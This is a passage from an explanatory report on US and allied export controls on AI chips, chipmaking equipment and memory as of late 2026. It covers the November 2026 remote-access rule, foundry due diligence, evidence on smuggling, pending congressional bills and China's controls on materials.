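|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip rule | Licence for China, based on computing power and link speed |
| October 2023 | Revised rule | TPP and performance density; more countries; Chinese companies' offices anywhere |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | Adds high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement, never enforced |
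| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a |
| April 2025 | Notices to Nvidia and AMD | Licence for the H20 and similar chips |
| January 2026 | H200 policy | Case-by-case review for some sales to China |
| July 2026 | New status for the United Arab Emirates | Easier access for approved buyers there |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Data centres that serve Chinese companies; five more countries |

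The 2023 rule also introduced a licence requirement based on where a company is headquartered. If the requirement depended only on the destination, a Chinese company could receive chips at a subsidiary in Singapore. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes.

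After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether this test still applied. BIS published guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Sales to China

Advanced chips for China still need a licence, but BIS no longer presumes it will refuse every application. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations a month later. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within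 both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

The Federal Register text requires the applicant to show that the sales will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from chips for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent barred companies from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, although the law firm Pillsbury notes that it may test a representative sample of each batch. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

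By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. These figures come from licensing records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. It still sells weaker chips there, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, puts these sales at $2.4 billion for the three months that ended in October 2026.

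China has put its own limits on purchases, mostly through unpublished instructions to companies and customs offices. In September 2025 the press reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed to comply with US rules. In January 2026 the press reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring in H200s, and later that Beijing had approved some purchases by large companies. Because the instructions are informal, outsiders can't tell how much of the absence of orders in May was due to China's limits and how much to the American conditions.

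### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent access to them. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention foreign data centres that kept the chips and sold computing time. BIS had also advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

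BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. A copy of BIS's website from 27 November listed no amendment. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

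The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

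National Law Review converts the threshold into numbers of GPUs. Exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or 95 eight-GPU servers. It takes 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. This is a small amount of hardware for AI training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, to train its V3 model in 2024. The threshold counts only the capacity available to the covered companies, so a data centre with 100,000 GPUs can serve small Chinese customers without reaching it.

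The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres", so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips between buildings that share resources and workloads as one system, even if the only link between them is digital. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. If the operator runs the two sites as a single pool, they provide about 12.7 million TPP in total, so the operator's suppliers need a licence. Neither site comes close to the limit if they are run separately. Training one large model requires fast connections between the chips, while answering users' requests can be spread over unconnected sites, so the rule probably restricts training more effectively than the use of finished models.

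Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where its parent company is headquartered. It covers a Chinese company's German subsidiary but not, at least under this provision, a German company's Chinese subsidiary. The word "for" extends the rule to intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers a customer headquartered elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

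Chip suppliers therefore have to know who their customers' clients are. BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data centre's own screening records, including whether people or companies in D:5 countries own or control any of its clients. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. These checks rely on documents. Repeating a sample of the data centre's computations, as in the verification schemes, would show what the chips computed but would not identify who paid for the work.

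Export control obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre installs chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies even to operators who took no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale notes that US-owned operators abroad get no exception. The de minimis rule does not exempt a foreign server, however small a share of its value the US-origin chips represent, if the person passing it on knows about the prohibited use.

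Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it is also unclear what happens to an operator who applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

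The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese shopping or video company can rent any number of chips for this purpose if the data centre provides it with computing only for that use and the exporter files a report with BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. BIS made the exception because it considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security than advanced general models, which it says could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the same GPU can run either kind of program, and an exporter cannot easily confirm from outside that a customer runs only recommender systems.

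### BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule

The introduction to the November rule also reinterprets the older control. BIS now says that, since 2023, chips have counted as "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing. Under this interpretation, a data centre with 200 H100s, far below the new threshold, would have needed a licence if a Chinese company used 150 of them. BIS tells companies that broke the rule as now interpreted to report themselves.

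Lawyers have good reasons to doubt this. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite, and BIS had supported a bill to extend its power to remote access, which would have been less necessary if it already had that power. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". A court could still accept them, since a company that orders chips through a data centre built for its sole use is hard to distinguish from an ordinary buyer. BIS's position is weaker for a data centre with many customers, one of which happened to pass 50%.

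The new threshold raises a similar question about BIS's authority, but that authority has a firmer basis here because Section 744.24 regulates the export and transfer of hardware that BIS already controls, and treats the rental as a forbidden use of it. The main dispute is likely to be whether an operator "transfers" a chip by giving a new customer a password.

### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

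The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers these countries to have an unusually high risk of diversion, in which chips are sent on to a forbidden buyer. These additions bring the destination list to about 45 countries, by Legal 500's count. The Commerce Secretary can add others, and BIS threatens import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

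Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the country licence, so Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without one. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If that data centre rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the separate data-centre provision would still require a licence.

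The United Arab Emirates gets more favourable treatment. Commerce upgraded its status in July 2026, and BIS presumes that it will approve licences for most chips going there. Companies on an approved list need no licence but remain subject to the data-centre provision.

The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists its other parts, including a control on the weights of advanced AI models and an exception for small orders. That exception would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold for Chinese companies' remote access is less than half that amount, but most customers in countries outside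 the list now face no licence requirement.

The rescission leaves in place the worldwide foreign direct product rule and an exception for chip manufacturing. The November rule also tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on chip designers.

### Evidence on smuggling and on the effect of the controls

AI chips are being smuggled, but nobody knows how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false shipping papers, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range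 is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports, online offers and similar evidence.

Trade figures are weaker evidence because high imports into Southeast Asia could result from smuggling, rental to Chinese companies or local demand. Nvidia has also said in its filings that many customers use Singapore only for invoicing, while the chips go elsewhere.

On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR. A listing is an administrative decision, not a court's finding that a company broke the law.

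The best argument for the controls is that Chinese companies act as if the restrictions hurt them. They have rented chips abroad, where they depend on foreign operators, and applied in large numbers for H200s, a model announced in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The rental market is evidence that smuggling had not met demand, since a company with enough chips at home would have little reason to send its work to Malaysia.

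Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build a rival industry. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said they had spurred Chinese competitors while Nvidia lost much of its market in China. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, because Huawei gains customers when Nvidia cannot sell to them. How quickly Huawei can serve them depends on its access to foundries and memory, which the United States restricts separately. DeepSeek's success with H800s also shows that a company can build a strong model with chips designed to comply with the rules, though it is unclear what the same engineers would have done with more chips.

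The US export rule on advanced AI chips burdens other countries. A data-centre owner in an allied country now has to tell its American supplier who its customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule affects lenders as well as owners and suppliers.

American policy is also inconsistent. If all of the nearly 880,000 approved chips were H200s, they would amount to about 14 billion TPP, more than a thousand times the amount that triggers the data-centre rule. If Chinese access to 758 H100s in Malaysia threatens national security, it is hard to justify approving 150,000 H200s for Tencent, although Commerce did examine each of the approved sales, while rentals took place without review. The November rule covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips inside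 the United States.

The evidence therefore indicates that the controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. It does not establish how far the controls have delayed Chinese AI, which would require knowing what those companies could have bought and built without them.

### Bills on chip location and remote access

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad, to reveal whether someone had diverted them. Commerce would choose whether the mechanism was software, hardware or periodic site inspections. Rehman (2026), who quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator can prepare for a periodic inspection, whereas a random one might catch missing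 chips.

The most demanding way to verify a chip's location is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret because either distance or network congestion could cause it. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

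The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. Tracking would help against smuggling but not against remote access, since a rented chip stays where it should be.

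In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act originally gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences for China. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

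The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), it would let Commerce require a licence for remote access itself when using the equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then no longer have to argue that a change of user counts as a transfer of the chip.

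## Export controls on fabrication, packaging, memory and equipment

A country that cannot buy enough AI accelerators can try to make its own. To do so, it needs a foundry, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and many specialised machines. The leading suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and nearly all of them use some American technology, so US law can also apply to most of these inputs.

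Every chip design must pass through a foundry, which makes foundries an attractive place to apply controls. But a foundry often can't tell what it is making, because it receives a file of geometric shapes and the same process can make a phone processor or an AI accelerator. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, explains why a foundry cannot simply work out a chip's TPP. The customer's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file. Even with permission, performance is hard to judge from the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may also never learn how many dies go into the finished component.

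### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

Since September 2020, US rules have barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The US added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

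Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million accelerators. The middle estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000. Although an Ascend 910C is slower than an H100, the dies ordered from TSMC under a false description probably gave China more AI computing power than the chips smuggled that year.

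The case also complicates any plan to check Nvidia's chips against Huawei's. Some of Huawei's Ascend chips contain dies made by TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's GPUs, so a verifier who wanted to compare independently manufactured chips would have to know who made the dies in a particular Ascend.

BIS already had a warning sign for foundries covering products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a controlled product.

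### The foundry rule step by step

The January 2025 rule relies on two properties that are easier to verify than performance. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can establish the number of transistors together with the packaging company. In its original form, the rule works as follows:

1. The foundry or packaging company asks whether the product is a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with three-dimensional transistors. If it is neither, the rule does not apply.
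2. If it is, the company must presume that the chip belongs in category 3A090.a, the stricter category for AI chips, and that its designer intends it for data centres.
3. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", the presumption falls away and the company can rely on the designer's own classification of the chip.
4. For any other designer, the foundry can rebut the presumption if it packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can make the same attestation for chips it packages. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
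5. If nobody can rebut the presumption, the company must follow all the rules for 3A090.a chips.

BIS approximates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. A die of 100 square millimetres on a process that fits 200 million transistors per square millimetre counts as 20 billion. The attestation covers all the dies in the package, so dividing a large chip into several small ones does not lower the count.

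Approved designers have passed a review by several US agencies. The first list of these designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Taiwan's MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. A separate list had 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join either list.

Authorized designers have not passed this review. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, and have no location or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a questionnaire, stating, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

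BIS designed authorized status as a temporary route. After a cut-off date, a designer keeps this status only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS originally set the cut-off at 13 April 2026, but an April rule moved it to 31 December 2026 (PolicyRisk, *More Time for Techies*, 2026). If BIS takes longer than 180 days to decide, an honest designer could lose its status while waiting.

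Nvidia is an approved designer, but its B200 is still a 3A090.a chip and needs a licence for China. Approval only allows the foundry to accept Nvidia's classification of a smaller chip as uncontrolled.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removes the attestations in step 4 for some designers, who must now be approved or authorized. According to National Law Review, the change applies if the designer is in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or any country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The US restricts D:1 over national security and D:4 over missile technology. BIS says it wants oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

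A Singaporean chip designer can still apply for approval, but a Chinese designer is ineligible, so its foundry cannot rebut the presumption.

The second change requires a foundry or packaging company to get a licence before shipping a chip to any country if the chip actually falls under 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved by BIS nor authorized. The January 2025 rule had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for a similar worldwide requirement, which lost its practical effect when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The new provision restores that requirement for these designers' chips.

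| Designer | Can be approved? | Can be authorized? | Attestation of a low transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Already is | Not needed | Not needed |
| Start-up in Germany or Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Still available |
| Start-up in Singapore | Yes | No | Removed in November 2026 |
| Start-up in Israel | Yes | No | Probably still available |
| Company in China | No | No | Removed in November 2026 |

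The Israeli entry is uncertain. Israel belongs to group D:4, but the 2023 rule exempted it from the licence requirement for AI chips that most of the group faces. According to BIS's summary, the narrowing applies to designers in places that face such a requirement, which suggests that it does not cover Israel.

The presumption for 16- and 14-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, but until November Chinese designers of small chips could avoid it with an attestation. Some press reports misdescribed the change. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* treats the presumption itself as new.

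### A phone processor from China

Xiaomi's XRing O1 is a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Xiaomi says it has 19 billion transistors on about 109 square millimetres. BIS's formula might give a somewhat higher count, perhaps 22 billion, assuming 200 million transistors per square millimetre.

The process is newer than 16/14 nanometres, so TSMC has to presume that a chip like this is a data-centre AI chip. Xiaomi is Chinese and cannot be approved or authorized. Before November, the chip could go to China without a licence if TSMC or an approved packaging company attested that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That attestation no longer counts. TSMC also can't use the ordinary exemption for less powerful chips that are not meant for data centres, because the presumption covers the chip's purpose as well as its performance. TSMC therefore needs a licence,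 even if everyone involved knows that the chip is for a phone.

Xiaomi can still buy phone processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek. Both are approved designers, so their foundries can accept that the chips are uncontrolled. The rule therefore gives Qualcomm and MediaTek an advantage over Chinese phone makers that design their own processors.

### An AI chip from an Israeli start-up

Suppose an Israeli start-up designs an accelerator with HBM, 60 billion transistors and a TPP well above 4,800. It wants TSMC to make the chip on a 5-nanometre process for a customer in Germany, but it has not yet obtained approval.

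The presumption applies and is correct in this case. The start-up can't be authorized, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, and no one could truthfully attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under the new provision, TSMC needs a US licence to send the chip anywhere, including Germany. A few weeks earlier, when the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, that shipment would probably not have needed one. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that have not already obtained approval.

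Its best option is to apply for approval, and to apply for a licence for any order that cannot wait. A start-up with engineers in Israel but headquarters in an eligible country would be better placed, since authorized status depends mainly on where the headquarters are.

### The shipment holds at TSMC and Samsung

Reports of what foundries did next come mostly from unnamed sources. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders on 16-nanometre and newer processes unless customers obtain US licences. Its sources say that Chinese AI chip designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

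Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC had also paused shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. This would make sense if TSMC had to check each customer's location and ultimate parent. The number of shipments affected and the length of the pauses remain unknown.

Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* relays a Financial Times report that Samsung, like TSMC, had paused some deliveries, and that the pauses included phone chips. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit, but the report did not establish that Samsung had suspended their orders. An industry insider told the newspaper that the US would probably license phone chips, but that licensing could delay manufacturing considerably.

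이형두 (2026) reports in South Korea's *Electronic Times* concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, which had used the attestation route to quickly process orders from designers abroad. Holland & Knight's 1 December analysis describes no relief for phone chips, though BIS could still narrow the rule after the comment period.

### High-bandwidth memory

Every accelerator needs HBM as well as processor dies, so Huawei could have millions of dies and still have no accelerators to sell. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the US control category for AI chips as 3A090.c. The rule covers stacks whose "memory bandwidth density", or bandwidth divided by area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per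 second from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks that SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea with American equipment. An exception lets suppliers send some slower stacks to packaging plants under conditions meant to track each stack. The HBM entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because the processor rules apply to the combined product. This may leave a loophole, as the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained HBM2E stacks attached to cheap, weak processors with joints that were easy to undo.

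BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but delayed compliance for certain items until 31 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. These items included HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in those four weeks, enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each. The delay spared companies from having to break contracts immediately, but it also gave China a stockpile that could last a year or more.

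BIS also restricts equipment for advanced memory factories, because the control on finished stacks would achieve little if Chinese companies could easily make their own. In January 2025 it widened its definition of advanced DRAM, from which HBM makers build their stacks. The original limits came from an industry roadmap that turned out not to match the chips factories produced. BIS raised the memory cell size limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the memory density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also expanded the definition to include dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that HBM requires.

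### Chipmaking equipment

US equipment controls combine a list of machines with an end-use rule. The list covers particular tools for chip lithography, etching, deposition and inspection. The end-use rule, in force since October 2022, restricts a much wider range of goods if they are going to a factory in China that makes advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight (2024), logic chips count as advanced if they are made at 16/14 nanometres or less or use three-dimensional transistors, and flash storage chips count if they have 128 layers or more.

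BIS identifies the most capable lithography machines by two measurements. The first is the smallest feature that a machine can resolve, which the rule calculates as

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light. "Immersion" machines put water between the lens and the wafer and reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres. Dry machines reach about 0.93, which gives a resolution of 52 nanometres. BIS's limit of 45 nanometres therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

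The second measurement is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns one pattern on top of another. A factory without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print fine layers in several passes with an immersion machine, but only if the passes line up. BIS controls immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less in one entry and those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres in another.

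American companies lead in etching, deposition and inspection, but the main lithography suppliers are in the Netherlands and Japan. Without those countries' cooperation, the US controls would have had a large gap.

| | Main suppliers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Listed machines, and most goods and support for advanced factories in China; since 2022, widened in 2023 and 2024 |
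| Netherlands | ASML | No EUV machines to China since 2019; licences for the best immersion machines since September 2023 and for two older models since September 2024 |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the December 2024 rule added eight entries to the control list and extended US jurisdiction over machines made abroad. One of its two new foreign direct product rules covers certain equipment for China, and the other covers sales to listed Chinese companies that help produce advanced chips. A foreign machine can fall under these rules just because it contains a chip made with US technology. BIS exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, leaving those governments to apply their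 own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia did not get the exemption.

### Servicing and spare parts

Modern chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, often from engineers the supplier keeps at the factory. Controls on this support can affect machines that China already owns. The October 2022 rule barred US citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days, American suppliers withdrew staff from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash storage.

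The US list also covers upgrades. Since January 2025 it has included products that improve an immersion machine's resolution and overlay enough to bring it within the control limits. It also includes products that increase by more than 1% the number of wafers certain lithography machines process per hour. Without such controls, a factory could buy a permitted machine and upgrade it later.

Dutch and Japanese companies face no equivalent of the American ban on supporting advanced factories. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to limit ASML's maintenance work in China, which would force customers to keep some machines running without ASML's help. It is uncertain how long they could do so. Chinese factories have had years to collect spare parts, and some components wear out much sooner than others.

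### Foreign-owned factories in China

Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an, SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. A strict equipment ban would have damaged these plants and the world's memory supply. The US therefore gave the companies temporary permissions in 2022 and later made them "validated end users", which let them receive approved equipment without individual licences.

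In August and September 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license equipment to keep existing factories running but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC then received annual licences for 2026. Annual licences give Washington more control than a permanent status because officials can review the quantities each year. They also make it difficult for the companies to plan investments that take several years to pay off.

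### Efforts to align allied rules

Differences between national controls matter commercially. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, or 39% of the suppliers' sales. Most of these purchases were legal, and many of the machines were for older kinds of chip. But the committee found cases in which Dutch or Japanese companies could sell to a Chinese customer but American companies could not.

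The MATCH Act, which may pass as part of the annual defence bill, is meant to close such gaps. Its sponsors want allied governments to adopt matching controls on equipment and servicing by a deadline, and the US to extend its own rules to companies in countries that miss it. American suppliers have an interest in this because they lose sales when only their competitors may serve a customer. Allied governments have reasons to resist. China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, and a government that lets the US decide which of its exports are lawful gives up much of its control over trade policy.

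### China's controls on materials

China has responded by restricting exports of materials whose production it dominates. Since August 2023, exporters have needed a licence for gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. In December 2024, a day after the US announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

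In April 2025 China required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Manufacturers use dysprosium and terbium in heat-resistant magnets, and yttrium protects the inside of etching machines. On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rules modelled on American ones. These would have covered foreign products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value, and would have required case-by-case review for use in logic chips at 14 nanometres or below.

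After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. Both suspensions have reached their original end dates, so companies that depend on these materials need to know whether Beijing has extended the suspensions. The suspensions did not lift the ordinary licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025.

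China's export controls on materials such as gallium and rare earths affect AI chips less than the equipment around them. Processors are made mainly of silicon, which many countries can supply. A shortage of gallium or rare earths would first affect power supplies, optical links, motors and chipmaking machines. Other countries can also reduce China's advantage by building their own processing plants, but this takes years. Meanwhile, the threat of shortages was enough to help bring about the 2025 truce.

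### Whether these controls bind harder than controls on chips

The export control on EUV machines is probably the most effective in the whole system, as no EUV machine is known to have reached a Chinese chip factory. The machines are much harder to smuggle than accelerators, which fit in a suitcase. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, only ASML makes them, and customers need its help to install and run them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

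The evidence that export controls delayed Chinese HBM is also fairly strong. Almost two years after the control took effect, China's CXMT was still missing from Counterpoint Research's HBM figures, despite its growth in ordinary DRAM. Chinese demand for old HBM2E stacks suggests that newer memory was hard to get. Part of the delay is due to technical difficulty, since Samsung also struggled for years to qualify its HBM with Nvidia.

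Chinese designers kept using TSMC even though this meant accepting American limits on transistor count and risking the loss of their supplier, which suggests that domestic foundries did not offer enough good capacity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in presenting the controls as effective, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the large stocks of dies and memory that Huawei had already acquired.

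Those stocks are the best evidence against these controls. China obtained millions of dies through a customer that TSMC failed to question, and millions of memory stacks because of a four-week delay. Because so few companies control this layer, a single mistake can let through far more than a smuggling ring could. Foundry controls also don't affect chips a country has already made, and stockpiles delay their effect.

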